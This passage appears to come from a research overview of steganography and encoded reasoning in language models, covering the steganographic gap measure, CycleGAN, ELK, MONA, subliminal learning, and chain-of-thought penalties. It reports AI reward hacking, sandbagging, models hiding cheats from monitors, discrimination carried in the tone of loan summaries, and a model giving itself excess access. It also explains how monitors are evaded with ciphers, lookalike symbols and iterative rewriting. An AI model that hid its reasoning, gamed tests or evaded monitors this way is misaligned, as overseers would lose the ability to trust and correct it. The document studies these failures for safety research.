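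The gap also narrowed when a sentinel had longer to think about transcripts in the Sun-and-Moon code, and the sentinel worked out the code more often. The researchers then trained another model to rewrite the four-word transcripts so that the sentinel could use them. The gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06, because the sentinel's gain rose from about 4 points to 48 while the receiver's stayed at 51. So a developer could use the gap both as an alarm for hidden information and as a target for training a translator.

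By the definitions used here, the models were doing encoded reasoning, not steganography, but the measure that Anwar and colleagues propose does not separate the two. A page of gibberish and a plausible soup recipe have the same gap if they are equally useful to the receiver and equally useful to the sentinel. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to know what a monitor is missing, but the gap cannot show whether a human reader would have noticed anything wrong.

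### Choosing a sentinel and a question

A harder test used GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI. The researchers fine-tuned it on reasoning written in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters, then had it solve programming problems while planting a backdoor, a flaw that a secret input triggers. The audit question was which input triggered the backdoor. The researchers excluded transcripts that contained this input in plain text.

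After 5,000 training examples, the fine-tuned model gained 87 points from its own ciphered reasoning. Ordinary GPT-4.1, which had not been trained on the cipher, gained 78. A monitor from the same family could therefore use most of the information in what looked like gibberish, and the normalised gap was only 0.10. The gap was 0.65 when GPT-5, a newer model, was the sentinel.

This result doesn't mean that GPT-5 was worse at breaking ciphers, because it frequently returned an empty response to ciphered text, even when the prompt described the task as decoding. The researchers suspect its safety training was the cause. Part of the apparent secrecy therefore came from the monitor not answering. After 6,000 examples, the gap for GPT-5 reached its maximum of 1.00, but by then the fine-tuned model gained only 24 points from the text. The normalised gap doesn't show how far the model's gain had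 fallen, so a developer who reports it should also report both models' gains.

Weak sentinels can mislead in the other direction. When given plain-language solutions to school maths problems, a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 32% to 91%, while a three-billion-parameter sentinel rose from 15% to 93%. The sentinel gained more because it started lower, and the gap was −0.19 before normalising. A code that lowered the sentinel's score by less than 19 points would still have left the gap below zero.

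The choice of question can matter as much as the choice of sentinel. In another test on school maths, the researchers inserted sentences such as "I am in evaluation mode" into half of the transcripts. They showed the receiver the originals and the sentinel versions, which shifted every letter thirteen places along the alphabet but left numbers unchanged.

| Question about the same transcripts | Receiver's accuracy | Sentinel's accuracy |
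|---|---|---|
| What is the answer to the maths problem? | 91% | 90% |
| Does the text mention being evaluated? | 95% | 50% (chance) |

The sentinel could read the solution from the numbers but could read nothing about the model's awareness of being tested. An audit that asked only about the maths would therefore have found nothing hidden. Anyone who cites a small gap in a training story has to state which question the audit asked and why a harmful model would have produced a large gap on that question.

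### The loan summaries

A task about loans shows how much can turn on the question. Farquhar and colleagues devised it in 2025. A model first writes a summary of a loan application, then decides from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. In the data, the applicant's nationality fixes the "correct" decision. A judgement based on income and expenses is right only about 70% of the time, so a model that earns reward for correct decisions benefits from getting the nationality into the summary. It also loses reward for mentioning nationality there. The summary is the only route from the first step to the second, and a precaution that forbids the mention of nationality fails if the model finds another way to pass it on. (Farquhar and colleagues also proposed a way of training that removes the incentive.)

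Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model. The rule was to reject every English applicant and accept every Welsh one. The model didn't discover a code by itself, so the researchers first rewarded it for writing negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, then continued with the original training. It reached about 90% accuracy, well above what was possible from the applicants' finances alone, so the tone of the summary evidently carried information about nationality.

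They then measured the gap, with the trained model as receiver and the model from before training as sentinel. Both saw the application with the nationality removed. With the summary, both predicted whether the loan would be granted with about 88% accuracy. Without it, the sentinel did worse than the receiver, so the sentinel gained about twice as much from the summary, and the normalised gap was −1.00. Neither could identify the applicant's nationality. Their accuracies were 44% and 46%, and the usable information was zero for both.

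Anwar and colleagues conclude that the model used a code but not a steganographic one, because any capable reader can tell a gloomy summary from a cheerful one. This is persuasive for the loan decision, since a monitor could tell what the second step would do by reading the summary.

It is less persuasive if the monitor wants to know whether the model discriminates. Someone who reads that an applicant's finances are worrying will expect a rejection and probably attribute it to the finances. The summary reveals the decision but misrepresents its cause, which makes it an unfaithful explanation in the sense used here. The gap of zero on the nationality question doesn't help, because it means that neither reader could extract the nationality. The trained model could write a summary that depended on nationality and still be unable to identify the nationality from it. A better test for discrimination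 would be to change the nationality on an application, keep the finances the same and see whether the summary's tone changes.

Whether the loan code counts as hidden therefore depends on what the reader was supposed to learn and on when the experiment stops. According to Anwar and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues' model at first used a code based on sentiment that anyone could read, then switched after many more training steps to a private code with a positive gap. The repeat experiment ended before any such change, because further training was unstable. A developer who measured the gap only once, early in training, could miss a code that later became private.

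The same loan task produced large gaps when the codes were deliberate. While criticizing tests that paraphrase a model's reasoning, Anwar and colleagues taught a model six ways to signal nationality, such as writing headings in capitals for English applicants and lower case for Welsh applicants. The trained receiver made the right decision every time and outscored the sentinel by 27 to 52 points, depending on the code.

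Two of these results suggest caution about the figures. With the code in the headings, the sentinel scored 48%, although it should have been able to reach nearly 70% using the finances. The summaries were longer and more hedged than the ones it had learned from, and it tended to accept everybody. It reached 65% when the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, so about a third of the original gap had come from the unfamiliar writing style.

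Another of the six codes described the same education and job history favourably for English applicants and unfavourably for Welsh ones. This resembles the code based on tone, but here the gap was 28 points. Among several differences between the two experiments, the sentinel's training may help explain the different results. Here the sentinel had learned to judge loans from 1,500 ordinary summaries, which taught it to look at the finances. The sentinel in the tone experiment had no such training and could take the tone at face value. Whether a slanted summary is judged to hide anything may therefore depend on what the sentinel has learned to look for.

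### Messages that leave no gap

The method works only if the developer can capture the text and replay it to both readers in a setting where their responses do no harm. Chains of thought usually meet both conditions. The method also assumes that the hidden information affects behaviour soon enough for the test to record it. If a model picks up a hidden instruction today and acts on it in a month, both readers may answer today's questions equally well.

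Missing context can have the same effect. Suppose a hidden note records only whether the right answer matches the colour of a banner on some website, and the colour is random. In a test without the website, the note is useless even to a receiver who can decode it, so the gap is zero. In deployment, the receiver sees the banner and can recover the answer. Anwar and colleagues prove a general version of this result and mention a worrying possibility, that the missing context is the model's own awareness of whether it is being tested.

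They also prove that for any finite list of audit questions, some hidden message leaves no gap on any of them. Such a message must be irrelevant to every question on the list, so adding questions can only reduce what goes undetected. Some undetected messages are harmless, such as a provider's watermark, which hides an identifier in the text but has no bearing on the answers. They regard this as an advantage, since a single hidden bit that decides whether an attack goes ahead can produce a large gap, while pages of irrelevant hidden text produce none. They suggest building the questions around particular threats, which is a sensible way to test a model, though a harmful model could still hide something the questions don't cover.

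The receiver may also underperform on purpose. If it acts as though its own reasoning doesn't help it, I_rec falls and the gap closes. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder than underperforming on an ordinary test, because a model that ignored its reasoning entirely would arouse suspicion. It would have to match the sentinel's performance, and the developer can keep the sentinel's identity secret or use several sentinels. Underperformance can also be unintentional, because the definition refers to the best each reader could do, while an experiment measures only what its prompts elicit. Prompting the receiver poorly can therefore hide a code, and prompting the sentinel poorly can make open text look secret.

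I_rec can also be low because the network works out the answer internally. The transcript may then be useless to both the receiver and the sentinel. If so, the gap is zero, even though the monitor has learned nothing about how the model reached its answer.

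## How a training objective can reward hidden messages

The steganographic gap can only reveal a code that a model has already learned. A developer can look for the risk earlier by checking whether the training objective would reward a hidden message.

It would if three conditions hold. One model writes a text that another model, or the same model at a later step, will read. The writer's reward depends on what the reader does next. And whoever checks the text judges only how it looks. Write x for what the writer knows, z for its text and y for the reader's action. Training then raises

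E[R(x, y) + A(z)],

where R scores the action and A scores the look of the text. Take two texts that look equally good. If the reader acts better after one of them, the objective favours that text, whether the improvement comes from a clear explanation or from a code.

A penalty for straying from ordinary writing discourages a code but doesn't rule it out. If the penalty has weight β, training still favors a code whenever it adds more reward than β times the divergence it causes. Suppose the reader must choose between two equally likely answers, the writer knows which is right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The writer can signal the answer by choosing "big" or "large", which causes the divergence of 0.69 worked out earlier. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07, while the reader's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, which adds 0.5 to the expected reward.

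Even then, the limits on Ray's argument apply. A code must earn more reward than an open statement, for instance because of a rule against mentioning the fact or a penalty on length, and a signal that the reader responds to must arise by chance during training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the loan task, describes an experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with the higher spending limit in half of them. They could have earned more by letting whoever had the higher limit win for a penny. During training they tried out signals for this, including one in which an agent opened at 0.0001 if its limit was above average and at 0.01 if it was below. These attempts earned more reward, but the agents always drifted back to ordinary bidding. The researchers attribute this to their learning set-up, which had to update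 several agents over long episodes.

### The map that contained a photograph

The best-known case of a network that did learn such a code involves pictures. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, converts images of one kind into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps, without needing matched pairs to learn from. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map. Another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks act as critics and judge whether the results look like real maps and real photographs. Training also penalises whatever gets lost on a round trip:

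‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖.

The designers hoped that this would make F draw each road and building where the photograph showed one, so that G could put them back. But a map contains much less detail than a photograph. Many photographs, with different roof colours and trees in different places, share the same correct map, so G can't recover the original from a map with no hidden information.

This arrangement meets all three conditions. F writes, G reads, F's score depends on G's reconstruction, and the critic judges only whether the map looks like a map. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a new photograph of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the map, but the dots were back in the right places in the reconstruction. The researchers saw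 the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other kinds of images.

To find where the details had gone, Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the map. The plain areas contained a faint, fine-grained pattern that a real map lacked. They added random noise to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed. Noise with a standard deviation of only three brightness levels out of 256 did almost as much damage as any amount of noise could. Smoother noise, which varied over two pixels or more, did little. So G was getting most of its information from the faint pattern and not from the roads and blocks a person would see. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, was enough to ruin the reconstruction.

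The researchers also pasted a tree onto a grass field in the photograph, in two different places, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. When they added one of the changes to a different map, G did not reliably draw a tree, so the code depended partly on its surroundings.

G had also adapted to the code. Chu and colleagues could make G produce a photograph of their choice from almost any map by changing the map imperceptibly. The required change shrank as training went on. They interpret this as cooperation between the two networks, with F learning to write the faint pattern and G becoming more sensitive to it.

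They suggest storing the extra information openly, for example in a fourth channel alongside the map's red, green and blue, so that F would not need to hide it.

CycleGAN shows that a code can arise when nobody intends one and neither network represents an observer. It is weaker evidence about how easily a language model would learn one. CycleGAN's training algorithm can calculate how a small change to each pixel of the map would affect the reconstruction, and use the result to adjust F directly. A language model writes whole tokens, and reinforcement learning typically adjusts it using only a score for the whole attempt.

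### Overseers who know less than the agent

CycleGAN's critic failed because F could add things to a map without the critic penalising them. The safety researcher Paul Christiano described a general version of this difficulty as the informed oversight problem. An overseer has to score an agent's work, but the agent may know something about the work that the overseer doesn't. An agent asked to produce original art, for instance, may copy a picture the overseer has never seen.

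In the notation of *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, agent A chooses an action y with true value U(y), and overseer B gives it the score B(y). The score should be an efficient estimate of the value from A's perspective. Roughly, this means that A cannot use what it knows to predict whether B has scored too high or too low:

E[B(y) − U(y) | everything A knows] = 0.

If A can predict B's error, training will teach it to choose the actions that B overrates. A hidden message gives the writer this advantage, because the writer's network produced the code and the overseer has to find it. A more capable overseer doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since no amount of inspection can detect messages hidden with the perfectly secure schemes described earlier.

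One proposed solution is to let B see A's thought processes as well as its actions, so that B has all the information A has. According to the entry, B would then need to understand something about how A's mind is built, and a solution that didn't depend on this would be preferable. The same problem can arise with a chain of thought, even though it is already in words, because A writes it, A reads it, and it affects A's reward. Another option is to use a copy of the agent as the overseer, since a copy knows whatever the agent knows. A commenter on *Proposal for an implementable toy model of informed oversight* doubted that copies of a network would provide useful oversight without further progress in making networks transparent.

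Christiano also considered rewarding the agent for explaining itself. Saunders describes this scheme in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. The agent chooses an action and an explanation, and its reward is the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is about the action. Saunders points out that these two terms conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the evaluation. If a neural network measures how informative the explanation is, the agent could score well on both terms by writing the explanation in a code that the network can decode and the overseer can't.

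### Answers that are useful to another AI

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a worked example of such a failure, in which a hypothetical AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. If a plan involves a thief putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor must in some sense know about the picture to forecast the video correctly. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor knows.

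They can train it only on questions that people can answer with confidence. At least two kinds of reporter do equally well on those. One honestly reports what the predictor knows, translated into human terms. The other reports what a person would believe after watching the video. If the diamond is gone but the video convincingly shows it in place, the honest reporter answers that it is gone and the other answers that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues tried to favour the honest reporter by penalising complexity, computation time and several other things, but for each penalty they could describe a plausible case where training would still favour the dishonest one.

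In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. The largest family of prize-winning ideas in its *ELK prize results* was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. In the usual version, an auxiliary model uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal activity. Honest answers should help it more than answers about what a person would believe, which leave out much of what the predictor knows.

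This reward can encourage hidden messages because the auxiliary model reads the answers, its success determines the reporter's reward, and people check only whether the answers seem right. The Alignment Research Center describes two easy ways to exploit it. The reporter can vary its phrasing and syntax without changing its meaning. It can also encode information in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose there are 20 such yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each has a 90% chance of being "no", independently of the others. Honest answers would then carry about 9 bits of information, while arbitrary answers could carry 20, so a lying reporter can be more useful to the auxiliary model than an honest one.

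Contestants proposed removing the variation in wording or allowing only a few possible answers, and also requiring answers to different questions to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center thought this could make a code much harder to compute, but found a further counterexample. The reporter could invent a complete and consistent account of the world and hide its message in details that the video doesn't settle. An extreme example is what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. Developers can leave out questions like that, but they have to ask whether somebody tampered with the camera, which the video may not settle either. The answer to that question could then be part of the code.

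In *ELK contest submission*, one of the winning proposals, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar require the model to make its predictions from the reporter's answers alone. They agree that simple measures, such as penalizing the entropy of the answers, do not deal with steganography in general.

These arguments concern the worst case and don't show how often training would find such a code. Christiano and colleagues look for a training method with no plausible counterexample, so they reject a proposal if there is one possible world in which training favors a code. The Alignment Research Center considered the code hidden in a consistent account a substantial extra assumption, so it still paid prizes for ideas that only this code defeats. A training story therefore cannot treat a text's usefulness to another model as evidence that the text is honest.

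### Imitation and reward in amplification

A single design choice can determine whether a training plan rewards coded messages. Amplification, another of Christiano's proposals, builds a strong overseer out of a person and many copies of a model. The person receives a hard question, splits it into smaller ones, gives those to the copies and combines their answers. The developer then trains the model on the result and repeats the process with the improved model. The developer can train the model by imitation or by reward.

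With imitation, the model learns to write what the assisted person would have written. For a question q and the assisted person's answer a, training lowers

−log p(a | q).

The average loss is lowest when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the assisted person's. A new code would shift the distribution and raise the loss, and no other term in the objective could offset the increase. Even if one copy of the model hid a signal in its answer to a small question and the signal later helped another copy, training would not reward the signal, because it compares the answer only with what the assisted person would have written for that question.

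However, imitation can preserve a code. The assisted person's answer may include passages that copies of the model wrote, and a model that imitates the whole answer will also imitate any patterns in those passages. *Note taking without hidden messages* proposes a way to stop such patterns from building up when models leave notes for one another. The method would penalise any stretch of a note unless it would have been likely under both a different model and an earlier version of the model that wrote it. It would also penalise length. A code could then grow only if the two models happened to arrive at the same one. The penalty would be weakest where several wordings are likely under both models, which is also where Ray expected codes to end up.

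When training uses reward, the model proposes an answer and a person scores it with help from copies of the model. If the developer also uses the final answer's score to train the smaller answers that went into it, all the conditions for hidden messages are in place. The developer can avoid this by scoring each answer separately. But the copies that help with the scoring still read the answer, so a signal that led them to give a higher score would earn reward. This is the informed oversight problem again, with copies of the model helping the overseer.

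Developers may still prefer training with reward because imitation limits the model to what the assisted person can already do. A model trained with reward can find answers that the person could recognise as good but would not have produced.

### Paying for each step separately

In MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind keep the reward but train the agent at each step only on the reward for that step, so later rewards don't reinforce earlier steps. To prevent the agent from becoming short-sighted, each step's reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be later.

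In the loan task, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the summary z on A(z) + R(y), where A is the penalty for mentioning nationality and R is the reward for a correct decision y. MONA trains the summary on A(z) alone and the decision on R(y) alone. A summary that secretly encodes the applicant's nationality may still lead to a better decision, but MONA doesn't reward the network for writing it that way.

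Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a causal influence diagram, a graph with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its reward. Under ordinary training, such paths run from each action through every later state, but under MONA they stop at the current step. A path still runs from the action to the overseer's approval, so the agent keeps an incentive to influence that approval and may learn to mislead the overseer.

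The researchers tested both methods on a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and ran each five times. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. An agent that doesn't use nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Agents trained the ordinary way scored well above this, while MONA agents ended up at about 0.4. Both kinds of agent kept the penalty for mentioning nationality below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, so a developer who looked only at the monitor would have seen no difference between them.

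The researchers then switched the nationality on each application and left everything else unchanged, including which decision counted as correct. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, but the MONA agent's stayed about the same. This is direct evidence that nationality was causing the ordinary agent's decisions. One pair of summaries, for a teacher whose income exceeds her expenses by $355 a year, shows how. When she is Welsh, the summary says she has a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When she is English, it says the "extremely low margin needs careful consideration".

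In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. They think this is because the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will state a useful fact openly just because the objective allows it, since tendencies from earlier training can make a code the easier option.

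The later step doesn't have to learn anything for a code to pay. In another variant, Farquhar and colleagues trained the summary without any reward from the agent's own decisions, as MONA requires, but based the approval on what happened when a fixed, untrained copy of the model read the summary and decided. The code came back. The agent learned to put nationality into the tone of the summary, and the fixed copy responded to the tone. What the overseer bases its approval on therefore matters a great deal, and the paper ranks the options roughly from safest to least safe. Applied to hidden messages, the ranking looks like this:

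| What the overseer's approval depends on | Could a hidden message earn it? |
|---|---|
| Whether the step would help the overseer to finish the task | Only if it misleads the overseer |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be to the agent | Only if it misleads the overseer |
| A prediction market or a hired research team | Yes, if the forecasters notice that the message will work and don't report it |
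| What a person or fixed model does next with the agent's text | Yes, as in the loan task |
| The real outcome of the whole task | Yes, as in ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a fixed copy of the model. Early in training the copy earned nearly as much reward as the agent, but later the agent earned more, and they inferred that it had switched to a private code. The gap doesn't establish a switch by itself, because an agent can also earn more by learning to make better decisions. The MONA agent had a similar lead of about 50% over the fixed copy even though its summaries were neutral.

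### What MONA costs

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, since it isn't trained to maximise the total. This can help when the measure is flawed. In a programming task, an agent wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. The ordinary agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on the tests it wrote for itself but did better on a separate set of good tests.

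MONA sacrifices real performance when the measure is sound. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose 37th move in one game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can improve on imitation. If the approval for a step is the value an expert could go on to achieve from there, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation. However, this requires someone to supply approval of that quality at every step.

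In January 2025, when AI agents were much less capable, the researchers recommended against using MONA on existing systems because the risks were still limited and better monitoring would cost less. They also stress that MONA removes an incentive to pursue plans over several steps but doesn't guarantee that a model won't pursue them. A model may do so because of a disposition it acquired elsewhere, or come across such a plan by luck.

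The size of a step limits what MONA can do for reasoning models. The paper defines a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. A model that writes a long chain of thought and then an answer has usually taken only one step. The reward for the answer trains every token before it, so training can still reward an early sentence that carries a code for a later one. To prevent this, a developer could divide the chain of thought into pieces and train each on approval alone. But then the model would no longer learn to reason by getting rewarded for correct answers, which is how reasoning models got good at reasoning. MONA is easier to apply between separate steps, such as when one agent hands notes to another or when an agent writes a plan to follow later.

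### Hidden traits without a reward

A model's output can carry hidden information even when training does not reward hiding it, as an experiment from 2025 showed. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a model that had not been told to love owls had no comparable effect.

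Misalignment also passed between models in this way. Cloud and colleagues used a larger model, GPT-4.1, that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated. A copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, while copies trained on lists from normal models almost never did. Nobody had rewarded the misaligned model for influencing the copy.

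The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preferences on to Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A short calculation suggests why. Let both models start with weights θ, and suppose a small amount of training moves the first model, the teacher, to θ + Δ. For any input x, let J be the matrix that gives the change in the network's output for a small change in its weights. The teacher's output differs from the original by about JΔ. If the second model, the student, takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

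Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can never be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever x is about. Lists of numbers will do as well as conversations about owls. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. It covers a single small step of training, whereas their experiments used many steps and only sampled text, so it explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

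In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf, Barez and colleagues (2025) later traced much of the effect to a small number of tokens, at points where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

Simmons's prisoners could get a message by reading a letter, but a student model picks up the trait only if it is trained on the numbers. When Cloud and colleagues put the lists in a model's prompt instead, the model did not take on the trait, so a test that compares two readers of the same text would probably find no gap. Subliminal learning is therefore not evidence that a model can pass itself a plan through its chain of thought. It matters for developers who train one model on another's output, for example when they filter a model's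 transcripts and train a new version on the ones that look good. Amplification by imitation is especially vulnerable, because each new model learns from text that closely related models helped to write. If one generation acquires a bad trait, the next may pick it up from answers in which neither a human nor a model could find anything wrong.

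## What happens when training penalises visible reasoning

If a model's chain of thought shows a plan to cheat, its developer may be tempted to penalise the plan. Doing so puts optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, meaning that training rewards or penalises what the reasoning text says. The penalty depends on what the model writes, so the model can avoid it by cheating without writing about it.

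### Why the cheating can outlast the confession

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests. It can attempt a real solution, which passes 40% of the time. It can also write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, which always passes. A monitor deducts p points whenever the reasoning mentions this trick. The average rewards are:

| What the agent does | No penalty | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
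|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a real solution | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A large enough penalty makes open cheating score worse than honest work, but it doesn't affect cheating that the agent leaves out of its visible reasoning. Honest work then scores best only if cheating is harder without written reasoning. For example, if the agent can pull off the cheat just 30% of the time without writing out the steps, a penalty of 1 makes the real solution the better choice. The penalty is therefore most likely to backfire on simple cheats, which take little written reasoning.

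Training strengthens whichever of the agent's actual attempts score well. An agent that already cheats will sometimes, by chance, leave out the sentence that reveals the cheating, but on a hard problem it may never find a real solution.

The penalty does harm here because it conflicts with the reward for the outcome. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) summarises work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who distinguish such conflicts from cases where the two rewards agree or are unrelated. A developer can remove the conflict by no longer rewarding the bad strategy. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an attempt at this. In early internal use, the model had sometimes given itself more access than it should have or taken destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised those actions and gave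 no reward for finishing the job, so doing the same things covertly would bring no reward. This only works for misbehaviour that the developer already knows about.

### Cheating that disappears from view

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The reward depended partly on a monitor that read the model's chain of thought. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought...* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reasoning about the cheat disappeared but the cheating continued.

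The result doesn't show what happened to the reasoning. The model might have encoded it, but the cheats apparently needed little written reasoning, so the model could also have just stopped writing it down. Either way, the developer would see a clean transcript and might conclude that the penalty had worked.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on a smaller scale in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. In one set-up, a model wrote short Python programs and could see the two tests that determined its reward. A third, hidden test checked whether the program worked in general. In another set-up, the model answered difficult maths questions, and the checker wrongly accepted any negative number. When the researchers added a penalty from a monitor, the model learned to write working that looked genuine and then give an answer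 that exploited the flaw.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that, for one such model from the Python task, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheats and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other attempts. A flagged attempt was therefore, if anything, less likely to be a cheat than an unflagged one. The researchers picked this version of the model because it often concealed its failures, so the figures show how bad the problem can get rather than how bad it usually is.

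Anthropic tested how well one of its training monitors resists repeated attempts to fool it. It took transcripts of cheating that a key part of the monitor reliably caught, and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious. After one rewrite, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every cheat would still have triggered a severe warning. When Anthropic allowed up to 50 edits per transcript and let the model see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the cheats dropped below the threshold for a severe warning. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against the monitor. But reinforcement learning against a monitor also works by trying many variants and keeping the ones that score well, so the test gives some idea of the risk a developer would take by training against one.

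### What models write in place of banned words

When the task does require written reasoning, a penalty can change the notation and leave the method alone. Skaf and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on the reward

r = r_task − p_CoT,

where r_task is 1 for a correct answer and p_CoT is a penalty for using banned strings in the reasoning. A simple text search acted as the monitor. Nobody told the model to use a code.

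On multiplication problems, the researchers first banned the asterisk, and the model wrote "times". They then banned "times" and several related strings, and the model switched to a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. When they finally banned about 70 synonyms and symbols, the model used a Unicode character that looks almost exactly like an asterisk but wasn't on the list.

In the coin-flip task, the bans covered "heads" and "tails". The "R" and "L" that Karpov called an open cipher stood for the two sides of the coin in one run. In other runs, the model used "S" and "D", or "P" and "D". It continued to track the coin flip by flip after the ban.

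To check that it was using the letters, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of its reasoning for it:

| Planted opening | Accuracy on 320 puzzles |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" | 98% |
| "Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "Flip 1: L" | 55% |

A fixed letter is wrong for about half the puzzles, so a model that bases its next steps on the letter should score about 50%. The actual score was close to that, which is good evidence that the model was using the letters as working memory.

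A third task tested how a model reasons about what other people know or believe, and training penalised it for using the characters' names. The model replaced the names with codes and also encoded names it had not seen in this training, so it had learned a general habit rather than a list of substitutions. Skaf and colleagues worry that a model could learn such a habit under a harmless-looking penalty, such as one for impolite language, and later use it to hide something dangerous. Their experiments don't test that last step. The codes were also undisguised, and a string search is about the weakest monitor a developer could choose.

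The coin code was surprisingly hard to produce. Only one of three runs with the final settings reached high accuracy while avoiding the penalty. If the penalty began too early, the model shortened its reasoning to almost nothing and could no longer solve the puzzles. The researchers had to ban the full words first, then add a milder penalty for "H" and "T", and adjust the training to keep the model's writing varied. Even then, in some runs the model kept writing "H" and "T" when changing a single letter would have earned more reward.

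The model had trouble finding a code, but when the prompt suggested writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, it learned to do so quickly and consistently. Elsewhere it found simpler ways to beat the monitor. For example, in a logic task that banned the made-up word "tumpus", it wrote "tumpsus".

These failures are some reassurance about small models and short training runs. A stronger monitor would have caught the misspelling and the lookalike symbol, and neither shows how readily a model can learn a well-disguised code. Commercial training runs also generate far more attempts, so a model is more likely to find a code by chance, and a model that already knows about codes might try one deliberately. A training story that relies on exploration being difficult therefore needs evidence from training at a comparable scale.

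Researchers have been running experiments on hidden messages between models for longer. Skaf and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mathew and colleagues as showing that pressure from the environment can lead models that communicate with one another to invent and use hidden codes spontaneously. The finding concerns steganographic messaging, so it doesn't establish that a model could work through a hard problem in the same code.

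### Keeping rewards away from the reasoning

Results like Baker's led many researchers to conclude that developers should avoid rewarding or penalising the chain of thought, so that the monitor serves as a held-out test. Anthropic treats its own monitoring and audits the same way. It builds a separate evaluation to reproduce any problem they reveal, and trains on a third set of data that resembles neither. When a monitor catches a model exploiting a faulty task, the developer should repair the task.

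Korbak and colleagues take a more qualified position than "never train on the reasoning", although their paper is often cited in support of that rule. They warn that rewarding short, well-styled or inoffensive reasoning may make it a poorer guide to how the model reaches its decisions. But they also think supervising the reasoning could plausibly make models safer, and they would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They ask developers to measure and publish the loss, and to consider going back to an earlier version of the model if the loss is too large.

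Pressure on the chain of thought can also be indirect. If human raters see it alongside the answer, it may influence their ratings, which then train the model. Showing the chain of thought to the public could create commercial pressure to make it look safe. Repairing faulty tasks also has a side effect over several training runs. The developer repairs only the faults that some model's reasoning revealed, so faults that models exploit without mentioning them remain.

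*Monitorability Is Trainable* challenges the hands-off policy more directly. Its method rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer, without consulting a monitor. For each prompt x, the model makes n attempts, each with reasoning z and an answer y. The reward for an attempt is

(1/|y|) [log π(y | x, z) − log (1/n) Σₖ π(y | x, zₖ)],

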